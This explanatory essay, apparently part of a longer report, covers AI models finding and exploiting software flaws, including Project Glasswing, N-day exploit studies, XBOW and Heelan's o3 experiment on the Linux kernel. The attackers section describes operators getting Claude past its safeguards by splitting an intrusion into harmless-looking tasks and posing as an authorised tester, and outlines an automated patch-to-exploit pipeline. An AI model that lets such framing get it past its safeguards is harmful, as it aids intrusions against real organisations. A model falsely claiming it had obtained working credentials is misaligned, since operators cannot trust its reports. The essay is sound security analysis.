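Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic also scanned more than a thousand open-source projects itself, and *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) breaks down the results by stage.

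| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Assessed and real | 1,587 |
| Assessed and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Reported and patched | 75 |

About 9% of the assessed candidates were false positives, which is a good result for code that people had often searched before. Another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. In April, critics had complained that Anthropic had based its claim of "thousands" of severe flaws on only 198 checked reports. Reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those. The larger sample in May was less favorable, since only 62% of the candidates rated high or critical kept a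 rating in that range. Still, 1,094 confirmed flaws is a large number for about six weeks of public work, and most of the candidates had not yet been reviewed.

Some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had assessed them. For those, Anthropic counts the model's own severity rating, so the bottom rows are not a strict continuation of the ones above. The fall from 530 to 75 is still largely real. Anthropic attributes it to many reports being recent, patches it may have missed, and overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

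The partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic gives no similar breakdown for these flaws, so the total is hard to assess. Mozilla's figure is more reliable because it counts fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148.

### From patch to exploit

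Every repair to software already in use also reveals the flaw to attackers, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one and work out what the change was meant to prevent. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. Attackers can then exploit the flaw until users install the patch. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster a model could turn an N-day into a working exploit. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public but that some users have not yet patched. The researchers, also at Anthropic, gave six models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the private reports behind them. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour,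 and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, wrote two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

For these flaws, the fix typically sat in Firefox's public source code for 19 days before a release containing it reached users. Firefox updates itself and ships fixes quickly by industry standards.

The researchers then tested the models on 21 patches for the core of Windows, for which they had no source code. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the patched flaws and used eight to give an ordinary account full control. Those eight exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each, and no other model produced one. Microsoft had described 14 of the flaws as unlikely, or less likely, to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and fully exploited one.

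These results narrow two of the gaps, because the model wrote exploits and did so without source code, but they leave much of an attack untested. The Firefox exploits targeted the engine running outside the browser, and the Windows exploits started from an account on the machine, which an attacker would first have to obtain. Xiao and colleagues list finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as remaining work.

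The AI Security Institute's simulated networks test more of that work. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest one, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The test therefore covered access and movement through a network, but hardly covered concealment. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

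### What attackers have done

The best-known early case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. The company believed a group backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of decisions per operation. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security firm doing authorised tests.

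Critics complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to check the story, and some doubted that the agent had been so independent. They had some support from Anthropic, which reported that the group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools and that the model sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. The few decisions humans made may also have been harder and more important than the many steps the agent carried out. Still, Anthropic's report was the first public account of an agent doing most of the steps of a real intrusion, which the defensive milestones of that year had not shown.

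Outsiders had little to go on besides what AI companies published. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence of AI use in real attacks had grown, but it cites security analyses by AI companies for this. Those companies can see what people do with their models, and they also have reputations and products to think about.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported an exploit for a zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company may have prevented this by discovering it first. AI's role is uncertain because a finished exploit rarely shows conclusively who or what wrote it.

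Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, that attackers were already using as zero-days in late August. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that analysts also attribute to language models. In one of these organisations, the intruders gained control of the whole network within minutes. In a separate case, criminals took over an organisation's cloud servers and used them to run a team of AI agents. Google's chief threat analyst told ITPro that their mass-exploitation campaign took six hours.

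### PHP's emergency fixes

On 21 October 2026, the developers of the PHP programming language released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell. The Next Web reported that month that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that an attacker could use the flaws to run code on a web server without logging in, and that about 70% of websites use PHP.

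Word got out before the fixes were released. Amazon's decoy servers, which it runs to attract attackers, recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attempts began shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Many organisations took their websites offline until they could install the fixes.

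The attempts mostly failed. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of them, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*; the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days. Most didn't work, and Google thought AI had probably written them. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation.

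The case shows that knowing about a flaw is different from being able to attack with it. The flaws were critical, attackers knew of them early, and capable models were available, yet for at least several days hardly anyone seems to have had a working exploit. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Defenders responded unusually fast because the flaws were famous, and officials who saw failed attempts could have missed a successful one.

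### Faster and cheaper, with old weaknesses

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, a fully automatic system that attackers had used against real targets. Two months earlier, the group had said it had not seen attackers do this. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system watches for patches to widely used software, compares the code before and after, works out the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it, with no person involved at any stage. Investigators found it on a server that also held victims' data, mostly from French media, entertainment and education websites. They judged from comments in the code that the operators were Russian speakers, but this is fairly thin evidence, and they did not name a group.

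This is close to the process that Xiao and colleagues tested in June, with delivery added. Both start from flaws that someone else has found and fixed.

The NCSC reached a similar conclusion from the incidents organisations report to it. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they used was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. A forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

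The agents also left many traces and were easy to detect. Google found the same. These attacks therefore seem to have been weakest at concealment, the step that the simulated networks barely tested. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, because an AI agent that finds a forgotten password can use it in an attack without exploiting any newly discovered flaw. Google's figures to August also show that attackers used only a tiny fraction of the vulnerabilities researchers disclosed. So far, attackers seem to have gained more from AI's ability to use known weaknesses quickly and on many targets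 than from its ability to find unknown flaws.

### Who gains more

The hopeful view is that defenders can look first, because a company can scan its own source code before release and remove flaws before attackers can use them against its customers. Google already does this daily with changes to Chrome. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, which people also feared would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but projects such as OSS-Fuzz made them a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path in the long run, although they think attackers could have the advantage for a while if AI companies release their models carelessly.

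Opponents of this view point out that patches for software already in use spread slowly and show attackers what to look for. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automatic defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is presumably that an attacker loses little if their agent breaks something, while a hospital cannot let a defensive agent switch off the wrong machine.

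Even keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may no longer work well. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn scattered public clues about a flaw into an exploit. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they often discuss and write fixes in public.

The two sides are partly talking about different software. New code can be searched for flaws before release, and a browser that updates itself leaves attackers only a few weeks. Old code is harder to protect because when Project Glasswing finds a ten-year-old flaw in a library, the fix exposes anyone who doesn't install it. Fixing many old flaws could therefore increase the risk for slow updaters for a time, even if the software ends up much safer.

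The defenders' head start is also short. Open-weight models have been about half a year behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and in May Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. By then, open-source maintainers had patched few of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Companies that fix their own code are faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Owners of medical devices and industrial control systems are the slowest. Xiao and colleagues single out these systems because many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods.

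## What people using chatbots could and could not see

Most people who use AI know it from a chatbot, and they may not have been able to notice how much better AI systems had become at finding vulnerabilities by 2025. In August 2025, for example, a new model disappointed many chatbot users in the same weeks that, according to XBOW, it roughly doubled the results of a hacking agent.

### GPT-5 in a chat window and in an agent

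OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after months of publicity. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints soon filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum. OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning, which disrupted some people's working routines and upset others who had grown attached to a particular model's manner. A new router chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025) reports that it failed at launch. The critic Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", according to Fortune (2025). Within days OpenAI promised to bring back GPT-4o, a popular older model.

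Some developers also complained of worse performance, but much of the anger was about losing access to older models and about a broken router. That anger is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 could attack a website.

XBOW replaced the models in its agent, a combination of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, with GPT-5 and left the rest of the agent unchanged. It published the results on 15 August. The table gives the main measurements from de Moor and Ziegler (2025), *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*.

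| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other set-up's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives among file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also repeated its live demonstration from the Black Hat conference the week before, in which its agent attacked real websites from HackerOne's programmes. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many of them in the same time. But it missed 30% of what the old set-up had found, and it sometimes produced cross-site scripting attacks that XBOW's validator wrongly accepted.

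XBOW had an interest in these results because it sells the agent and argues in the post that a model needs a platform like XBOW's to show what it can do. The live comparison was also a single short run, so luck could have mattered a good deal. But changing only the model is a sensible way to isolate its contribution, and the separate measurements mostly agree.

OpenAI's own tests had shown no such gain. GPT-5 scored about the same as o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and slightly lower on hacking puzzles. It could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. So OpenAI missed the improvement, as chatbot users did. OpenAI did warn that its scores were probably lower bounds, because better software around the model might raise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly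 got more hacking ability out of some other models than pre-release tests had measured.

De Moor and Ziegler think GPT-5 did better because of two skills. It could write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a website and, depending on the results, attacked it in the same step. It also stopped reasoning to gather information when it needed to. Earlier reasoning models had often made XBOW's agent worse. One of them, DeepSeek R1, reasoned for many minutes about where a flaw must be before sending the website any requests, then wrote an elaborate attack in which every address was wrong. Planning a holiday or explaining a contract requires neither skill, so a model can improve greatly at both skills without seeming cleverer to someone using a chatbot for such tasks.

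GPT-5 did not find flaws in every agent, though. *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* (strayvoltage, 2025) describes a professional tester's two and a half days with the model in Strix, an open-source hacking agent. The agent found nothing on a WordPress site with several easy flaws. The tester then wrote a one-line page that displayed whatever a visitor typed after "name=" in the address. The agent tried long lists of possible page names but never the word "name". Once the tester supplied it, the agent found the flaw and spent about a dollar confirming it, a job that a standard scanner did in under a second. The whole trial cost $7.89 and produced only that one find.

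The tester admitted to a bias against AI, gave up whenever the agent seemed stuck for 40 minutes, and wrote, "I fully expect this post to age badly". Still, the results were probably typical of what a curious person could get at home. GPT-5's place in the university penetration test had also depended heavily on which agent it ran in. Someone trying free tools in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that AI could not find real software vulnerabilities.

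### One hundred questions about the Linux kernel

Three months before GPT-5 was released, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan ran an experiment without an agent. While examining ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, he had found a flaw by hand, CVE-2025-37778, and he wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. The model had no tools, as in an ordinary chat, though Heelan sent his requests from a script.

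The known flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. When someone logs in again on a connection that is already logged in, ksmbd releases the record of the current user. The code assumes that either the next step will create a new record or nothing will use the old one, but an attacker can make both assumptions fail. Heelan considers the flaw neither trivial nor very complicated, and says he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

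In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes giving the model about 3,300 lines of code: the code that handles a login request, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and passes them on. His prompt explained what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and asked the model to look for use-after-free flaws and to report nothing rather than report a false flaw. He had not tested whether this wording helped and compares it to saying a prayer. A script then sent the same request 100 times.

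| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

With the shorter code, o3 wrongly concluded in 66 runs that there was no bug. Heelan counts another 28 false positives, reports of flaws that were not there. Together with the runs that found the bug, these figures add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly off or a couple of runs produced more than one report.

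For the last row, Heelan gave o3 the code for every type of request at once. It did worse on the known flaw, but among its other answers he found a report of a flaw he had not known about. The file-sharing protocol lets a client open two connections and attach both to the same session. If one connection logs off while the other is still processing a request, ksmbd releases the user record that the request needs, because the logoff code waits only for unfinished requests on its own connection. Depending on the timing, an attacker might crash the kernel or corrupt its memory, which, according to o3's report, could let the attacker run code in the kernel.

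This flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2025-37899. The entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same mistake and links to the kernel developers' fixes. Heelan believed this was the first publicly discussed case of a language model finding a flaw that depends on how several connections share an object.

Heelan also learned from the report that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He had suggested releasing the user record and then immediately erasing the program's reference to it. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. When he reread o3's reports on the first flaw, he found that some but not all contained the same error.

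Heelan chose the target, selected the code, named the type of flaw and recognised the one good report among many bad ones. Few chatbot users could have done that. But the model found a real flaw in the Linux kernel by reading the code, and paying ChatGPT users could use the same model.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each run has the same chance p of finding a particular flaw, and that one run's result does not affect another's. The chance that a single run misses is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the success rates from Heelan's experiment, this gives:

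| Chance per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (o3, longer code) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 8% (o3, shorter code) | 8% | 57% | over 99.9% |

Chatbot users usually try a task only once, as in the first column. Someone who tried each of Heelan's three models once on the shorter code would have had an 89% chance of seeing all three fail, and would presumably have decided that nothing had changed, even though the models had improved. Someone who ran each model a hundred times would probably have seen the improvement, going from no finds to a near certainty of at least one.

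These percentages are rough because the counts are small. Chance could explain the difference between 3 successes and 8, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 8.

The formula also applies to one flaw at a time. A model that succeeds on 8% of its attempts across many flaws may have an 8% chance on each, in which case repeated runs will eventually find nearly all of them. Or it may find 8% of the flaws every time and the rest never, so a hundred runs will find no more than a single run would. Real models are somewhere in between. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hundred failures show that repetition doesn't help a model whose chance is close to zero.

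Repeated runs also produce more wrong answers. If each run has a 28% chance of producing a false report, ten runs have a 96% chance of producing at least one, compared with a 57% chance of finding the real flaw. Taking the most common answer doesn't help, because the model found no bug in two-thirds of Heelan's runs. The user needs another way to recognise the right answer.

A sanitizer can automatically confirm many memory flaws. The logoff flaw is harder to test because it depends on timing, so a program can run a thousand times without showing it. Heelan had to use his own judgement, and with the longer code he estimated about 50 false leads for each real find. Checking those would take 25 to 50 hours at the half hour to an hour per report that ImageMagick's maintainer described, though an expert who knows the code can surely dismiss many of them faster. An automatic check, like Naptime's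 controller or XBOW's validators, removes most of this work.

### Why everyday use showed so little

The simplest reason chatbot users could not see these advances is that hardly anyone asks a chatbot to find vulnerabilities. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of the messages people send it, found that 73% of messages in mid-2025 had nothing to do with work, according to a co-author's summary on forklightning. Practical advice, writing and looking up information made up nearly 80% of the total. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, and searching code for security flaws can only be a small part of that. A reader of the post suggested that programmers had moved to other tools, such as GitHub's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. If so, many of the people best placed to notice a change in ChatGPT were using those tools instead.

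Most users were also using weaker models. Willison (2025) quotes figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day. When GPT-5 arrived, that share rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the Plus plan. So when Heelan published his experiment, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers probably did not use a reasoning model, the kind he had used, on a typical day. Fast Company (2025) attributes the gap between OpenAI's expectations for GPT-5 and its reception to this low use. That can explain only part of the gap, since GPT-5 gave many more people a reasoning model and many of them still disliked it.

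A user who asked the right model the right question still lacked the program, a debugger and a sanitizer. In the Naptime tests, tools and room to reason greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the simpler tasks. Spending more also helped, as the larger token budgets in the Lyptus study showed, but a chat user typically pays a fixed monthly fee and stops after a few replies.

Disclosure rules held back the details of what others had found, including Big Sleep's twenty vulnerabilities and most of XBOW's reports. But a delay of about 90 days can't explain why outsiders missed a two-year trend. Product safeguards also hid some of what the models could do, as did restricting the release of models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

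Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but the causes do not all affect the same people. Most users never ask about code, so they would have seen nothing even with a perfect debugger and an unlimited budget. For the few programmers and security researchers who did ask, single attempts and the lack of an automatic check were probably the main reasons they did not see what the systems could do.

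### Was it hidden at all?

The organisations behind these results were eager to publicise them, so "hidden" may be too strong a word. Google announced Big Sleep's find on its blog within weeks, DARPA presented its winners on stage, and XBOW advertised its ranking. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reported an early count of 15 zero-days from the CyberGym benchmark, and said Brendan Dolan-Gavitt expected AI to lead to more zero-day attacks. It also reported that the AI systems had found only about 2% of the flaws, so an attentive reader would have learned of the systems' limits too.

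Developers reported the trend as well as the individual finds. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gave scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for coding agents, scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the figures the same day, along with OpenAI's warning that its next models would probably pose a high risk. Anyone who followed technology news could have known that something was happening, but people could not confirm it by using their own chatbots. A company's announcement is easy to discount when one's own experience seems to contradict it, and the GPT-5 launch, which followed months of promises, had just given people a reason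 to discount OpenAI's.

A specialised system can succeed because of parts other than its language model. BugBuster did well at discovery in DARPA's final with very little help from models, and in the OpenSSL find of 2024 a fuzzer did the searching. Successes like these revealed little about language models in particular, and a chatbot user who concluded that the model alone could not have achieved them would have been correct.

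The objection is weaker against XBOW's August test, in which only the model changed, and it barely applies to Heelan's experiment, which involved only the model, a short script and Heelan himself. The Strix trial does support the objection, since a capable model in an unsuitable agent achieved almost nothing. The model and the software around it seem to multiply each other's value, so it makes little sense to ask which of them found a flaw.

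The maintainers who received invented reports had evidence against chatbots. Daniel Stenberg at curl judged chatbots by what people sent him, much of which was nonsense. He was right that an unassisted chatbot was a bad way to find vulnerabilities when the user could not check its answers.

Heelan's numbers show how this can be true of a model that also finds zero-days. Suppose 100 people had each given his shorter code to o3 once and forwarded every report to the kernel's maintainers. The maintainers would have received about 28 false reports and eight correct ones, all describing the same flaw. With the longer code, false reports would have outnumbered real ones by around fifty to one. The maintainers would have been justified in calling these reports slop. Heelan found a zero-day among the same answers because he could tell which one was right.

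The invented vulnerability reports that curl received were strong evidence of how people used chatbots, but poor evidence of the most a model could do. Maintainers found it hard to distinguish the two from the reports they received.

### What the public believed

The claim that chatbot users underestimated AI's hacking ability in 2024 and 2025 is an inference from how they used chatbots. No survey located for this period covered what people thought AI could do in this area, such as whether it could find an unknown flaw in a web browser.

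The most relevant surveys measure worry about cyberattacks. In *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2025), by the polling company Verasight, 85% of 1,509 US adults said they were concerned about cyberattacks using AI, 9% were not, and 6% were unfamiliar with the topic. Verasight finished the survey on 4 August 2025, three days before GPT-5 came out. The result counts against the idea that the public was complacent, but a person can worry about AI-written scam emails, or about hackers in general, without any view on whether a model can find a flaw in SQLite.

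The company asked a similar question a year later, about large-scale attacks on hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% were at least somewhat concerned. That was five points higher than before, but the wording had changed, so the rise does not show that concern had grown. Among people aged 65 and over, 34% never used AI tools and 61% were very concerned about such attacks. Among those under 30, 16% never used them and 42% were very concerned. Age affects many attitudes, but this pattern does not suggest that people learned to worry by using chatbots. In the same survey, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe.

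Other surveys asked about AI's abilities, but they covered different abilities or different groups of people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public and AI researchers about abilities such as composing a hit song and serving as a therapist. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority of US adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This fits the idea of hidden growth, but the question was about AI as a whole.

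In October 2024, the month Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw, Alger (2024) described a report for which the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd had surveyed 1,300 hackers from 85 countries. According to BetaNews' *Over 80 percent of hackers believe the AI threat landscape is moving*, 77% of them used generative AI and 71% said it added value to hacking, up from 21% in 2023. The survey shows that people who tried AI on security work were seeing a change well before the famous results of 2025. It doesn't show that experts missed anything, because only 22% thought AI outperformed human hackers, and on the evidence of 2024 the other 78% were right.

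The survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) measured what national security practitioners believed AI could do, and deliberately excluded the public. Of those practitioners, 92% judged that AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own and faster than experts.

### How far the gap had closed by 2026

The ability was much easier to see in 2026 for anyone who looked. In April, XBOW (2026) reported that on its own benchmark, GPT-5.5 did better without a website's source code than GPT-5 had done with it, and that with the code, GPT-5.5 did so well that the benchmark was no longer much use. In June, the company wrote that a leading model simply pointed at a web application and told to find vulnerabilities "will probably find something" (XBOW (2026)). This was an admission against its interest, because XBOW sells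 the tools that such a model supposedly needs. XBOW still argued that companies need those tools to cover all their software and check the findings safely, but it conceded that an attacker needs only one way in.

Restricting access to the strongest models did not keep their hacking ability out of reach for long. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten. With so few attempts, a difference of one success is not meaningful. The GPT-5.5 result came within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement. Schneier points out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with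 more help from the person prompting it.

Ordinary products also came to include agents that can read a whole project and run programs. One such agent, OpenAI's Codex, had roughly 8 million weekly users by mid-July 2026, and more than a million people used it for work other than software development, according to company figures in The Next Web (2026). Codex gave its users, on their own computers, much of what Heelan's o3 had lacked. People like them sent most of the many accurate reports that curl received that year.

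Codex users were still a small minority. In August 2026, their number was little more than 1% of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 17% of US adults used AI tools several times a day and 24% never used them. A heavy user who only asks for help with letters, recipes and homework is no more likely to see a model find a vulnerability than someone who never uses AI.
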